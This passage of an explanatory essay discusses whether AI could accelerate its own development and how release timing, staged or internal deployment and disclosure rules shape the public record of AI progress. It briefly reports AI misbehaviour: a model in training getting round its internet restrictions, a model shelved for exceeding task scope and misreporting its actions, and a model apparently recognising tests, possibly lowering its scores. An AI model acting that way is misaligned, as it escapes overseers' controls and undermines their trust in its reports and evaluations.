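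The productivity gain per point so far looks smaller than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

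The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed growth in efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. Changing only that input in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, which the reported 9% would exceed. But if the true productivity gain was twofold rather than fourfold, each point was worth only about 4%, which is below both thresholds. These calculations help show what to measure, but they can't yet establish whether AI progress exceeds the threshold.

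### Growth spurts

A loop can also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing needs tenfold reduces the total from 100 units to 55. A second tenfold cut reduces the total only to 50.5. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could help with the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues consider such growth spurts likely, because AI helps most where software can easily check the result.

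They distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. If only the narrow ones accelerated, AI's abilities would become even more uneven. Continual learning could belong to either group. An AI system might find a better learning algorithm, because researchers can test one on a computer, or it might keep improving its scores on coding tests without getting much better at learning a job's unwritten skills.

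AI's weaknesses in research seem to be shrinking gradually. People often say AI lacks research taste, the ability to choose what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The gain is incremental, although the comparison covers individual decisions and not the direction of a whole research programme.

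### Two conditions for an explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds the bottleneck into a model that divides research into many tasks, which all contribute to the result and can only partly replace one another. AI can do some of the tasks, and people have to do the rest. Simpler economic models add up all research effort, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

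In his model, AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone doesn't produce an explosion because the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and improving capability alone doesn't either, because the company must spread a fixed supply of computing power over more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which means the return on each must exceed 1.

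For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort:

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07.

Each doubling of total research effort has therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than it needs to be.

Capability is harder to measure because no complete list of AI research tasks exists. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and task lengths to estimate how quickly AI is taking over the work. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, so three doublings would reduce the share left to people from 100% to about 6%. After excluding progress that came from more computing power, he estimates a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

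Every number in the calculation is uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Capability alone was fast enough in 37%, efficiency alone in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He says that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose and data from the past. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations.

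The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. With the lowest estimate, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training, the efficiency return would be about 0.1 and the loop would quickly fade. The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues has the same weakness, although they mainly use the efficiency of training and Tadepalli mainly uses the efficiency of running a trained model.

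Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, which may well be a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a million AI researchers had to queue for the same chips to test their ideas, progress would be slower than the simulations suggest. The model may also understate progress, because it gives little weight to AI that chooses research directions far better than any person, counting this only as doing an existing task more efficiently.

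This model doesn't easily account for a missing ability such as continual learning. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer, so the share left to people always shrinks as the horizon grows. But if some research tasks of every length depend on experience that AI can't retain, the human share might stop falling at, say, 10%. Progress would then fail the capability condition until someone developed the missing ability.

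That would not necessarily prevent a large spurt first. If tasks could not replace one another at all, leaving 10% of them to people would limit research to ten times what the people could produce alone. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli uses as his baseline, the limit is about 370 times, which could be reached only with unlimited efficiency. A remaining gap could therefore limit research severely or only slightly, depending on how easily a laboratory can compensate by doing more of what AI is good at. Published estimates range from hardly at all to quite easily.

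### What Anthropic reported

The most direct evidence from inside a laboratory is Anthropic's September 2026 report on the pace of its own AI development. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its research and development into 378 categories, weighted them by the staff time spent on each, and rated how far AI had automated them. Anthropic says that as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and has published only the combined shares, so outsiders can't see which tasks remain to be automated.

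Anthropic did not attribute a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress to AI. That is consistent with AI leading 26% of the work. If that 26% had taken no time at all and nothing else had changed, progress would have been only about 1.35 times as fast, and the real gain from that share was smaller because supervision takes time. To double the pace, AI would also have to make people about one and a half times as fast at the rest of the work.

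Two months later, METR estimated a doubling, which suggests that this may have happened, though METR may have measured something different. A lasting doubling would shorten Patel's estimate of five to ten years for human-level continual learning to between two and a half and five. Kokotajlo's estimate of one to three years would require considerably more acceleration than either report describes.

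## How release decisions make progress look smooth or sudden

Anthropic chose to publish how much of its research Claude leads, and the public would not otherwise know the figure. Outsiders likewise learn about new models when a developer releases one or publishes its test results, so the record of AI progress depends partly on when companies choose to do so.

Suppose a laboratory's best model gains 15 points a year on a capabilities index, close to the recent pace of the Epoch index. If the laboratory releases its newest model every two months, customers see steps of 2.5 points. If it releases nothing for a year, they see a single step of 15 points at the end. The laboratory's staff see the same progress in both cases.

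The single step would feel like a jump, but its discontinuity under AI Impacts' formula is zero, because a year's worth of progress arrived after a year. The formula can still mislead if progress speeds up while outsiders can't see it. If the withheld model gained 45 points in the year instead of the usual 15, its release would look like a two-year discontinuity (45/15 − 1 = 2), even if it had improved at a steady pace throughout. With a release every two months, outsiders would have seen the steps grow from 2.5 points to 7.5 and noticed the faster pace early.

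Competition fills many of the gaps between any one company's releases. If six equally good laboratories each release one model a year, two months apart, the public record rises by 2.5 points at a time. The smooth line on the Epoch index may therefore be partly due to companies releasing models at different times. But rivals' releases can't reveal a secret lead. If one laboratory is ten points ahead of everyone else when it releases a model, the public record moves eight months ahead of trend in a day.

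### Releasing in stages

A company can also make a real jump look gradual by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 shows how this could work. OpenAI released the smallest version first and larger ones over the year. The largest already existed when the smallest came out, so the stages reflected OpenAI's growing confidence that release was safe rather than improvements in the model's abilities.

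OpenAI has since made frequent release a general policy because it came to believe that deployment aids safety. But its 2025 statement says that if a model's risks outweigh its benefits, OpenAI may confine it to controlled settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies it develops. Under the last option, the public might get a new medicine without being able to test the AI that designed it.

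### Building superintelligence before selling anything

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, began with the opposite plan, a "straight shot" to superintelligence with no products along the way. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued both for and against this plan. In its favor, he said a company that doesn't sell AI can concentrate on research and come out only when it is ready, instead of having to join a "rat race" and make difficult trade-offs.

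Sutskever also thought the plan was more affordable than it looked. His company had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but they spend much of their money running models for customers, and they also pay for sales staff and research on product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that rivals divide their research among many projects, and that testing a new idea doesn't require the largest scale. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he compared to about two of today's. If he is right, a company with no product could discover a powerful new method without outsiders seeing any sign of it.

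His main argument against the plan was that people can't grasp what powerful AI is like from essays and have to see it at work. He said he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", since even most people who work on AI can't imagine future systems. He said only that this change of mind might affect the company's plans. The research might also take a long time, which would be a practical reason to sell something sooner.

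The two policies differ less than they seem to, because Sutskever expected even a straight shot to end in a gradual release. He compared the first superintelligence to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little and learns each job after starting it. Customers would then see steady improvement, but the first version they used might be far more capable than any earlier product.

He also predicted that AI companies would become much more cautious once AI began to feel powerful. This largely came true in 2026, though the companies were most alarmed by how their own agents behaved in tests and training, which they could have seen without selling anything. Until Safe Superintelligence releases a model or publishes results, forecasters can't tell from any chart whether it is ahead of its rivals or years behind.

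### Models for selected customers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing offered the model to organisations that could use it for defence. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic said it was extending the project to about 150 more organisations. Approved customers could use the model through a cloud service, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), so technically it was already a product.

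Anthropic also published a 244-page model card. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never done this for a model it wasn't selling. WaveSpeed, a software vendor, quotes the card's results on its blog. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the 2026 US mathematics olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was only two months old. On a software repair test, the gain was smaller, from 80.8% to 93.9%.

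These gains date from April if progress is measured by published scores, but from June if it is measured by what anyone can buy, because that is when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. At 15 points a year, a two-month delay shifts the index by only 2.5 points. The delay therefore matters little for a yearly trend, though it matters much more to a company that has to defend its computers against whoever gets access first.

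By September, Anthropic was selling one model as two products with different levels of safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 had fewer restrictions than Claude Fable 5.1, so two customers could get different results from the same model. A test of Fable measures the model and its safeguards together, much as a test of an agent measures the model and its harness.

### When the product gets worse as the model improves

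OpenAI faced a similar problem in September, when it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, with no human involved. OpenAI released Astra two days later, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

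Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and planned to offer looser settings only to a small, separately approved group. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company considers the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security work. An ordinary customer would therefore have seen the model's help with security get worse in November, although its success rate in the test had risen by 22 percentage points.

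Published test results can also disagree about how much a model has improved. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card by the blogger thezvi, points out that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. OpenAI had also seen more signs that the new model could tell when it was being tested, and thezvi suspects that this lowered its scores. The two sets of tests may have measured different skills, but if he is right, published scores could make progress look slower than it is.

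### Cancelled releases and paused training

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it in late September, saying it wasn't good enough at staying within the scope of its tasks or at telling users what it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI did sell smaller 6.1 models. By its own account, one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. So in October customers saw prices fall while the best model on sale stayed the same.

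Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably had little effect on the long-run trend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, enough time for a gain of about three points at a rate of 15 points a year. If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out halfway between them, customers might have seen two steps of about 1.5 points instead of a single three-point step. Cancelling a release has a larger effect when the company has nothing else ready for a long time.

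Pausing training, unlike withholding a finished model, delays progress inside the company too. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. At 15 points a year, 11 days of progress is about half a point and six weeks is about 1.7 points. An outsider who sees only a late release can't tell whether the model was waiting for approval or didn't exist yet.

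### Using a model before selling it

A company can put a model to work as soon as its own staff are allowed to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages with a safety review between them. Researchers first train and test a model in sealed environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it to customers. In the second stage, staff can give the model access to the internet, the company's code and its internal messages. A company could therefore run many copies of its strongest model as a research workforce long before anyone else could buy it.

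Release delays matter most if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the public always gets a model six months after staff do. If models improve by 15 points a year, the staff's model is 7.5 points better than the public one. If the internal pace doubles to 30 points a year, the gap grows to 15 points within six months, even though the delay hasn't changed, and customers don't begin to see faster progress until then. Forecasts based on released models would be most out of date when research was accelerating.

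A company might also lengthen the delay on purpose. Every chip that serves customers is unavailable for research, so if AI models became valuable enough as researchers, the company would have a reason to keep its best model for internal use and sell an older one. Hanson's UberTool planned something similar. In 2026, competition still gave companies a strong reason to release models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and even Mythos Preview had a public counterpart within about two months. But Astra was also the first model OpenAI sold that met the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI, so the incentive to keep such models internal may be growing.

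### What developers have to disclose

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, warned in a 2025 report that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first, with almost no governance. Some rules now apply before a model is sold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a Critical threshold needs safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". However, this is a company policy, and it requires safeguards more than public disclosure. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 both have a section on internal deployment, but OpenAI published each card when it launched the model. A company that never sold a model might never publish a card for it.

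California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are not public, so they help officials more than forecasters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets such laws, also depends on legal thresholds for computation. The new algorithm that Byrnes expects would need little computation, so it would probably fall below those thresholds, and this is the case where advance warning would be most valuable.

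Outside assessors may reveal more about unreleased models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to internal material, including some unreleased models. Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months, and one of its two public reports will cover internal deployment. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. The first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, so they may show whether an unreleased model behaves well without showing how capable it is.

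By the start of December, OpenAI had also published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. OpenAI wants developers to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to set shared limits on AI capability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit. Published perplexity records could also reveal progress that a company had not yet turned into products.

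But outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A chart of perplexity alone could therefore have missed the clearest acceleration on the Epoch index, which came with reasoning models.
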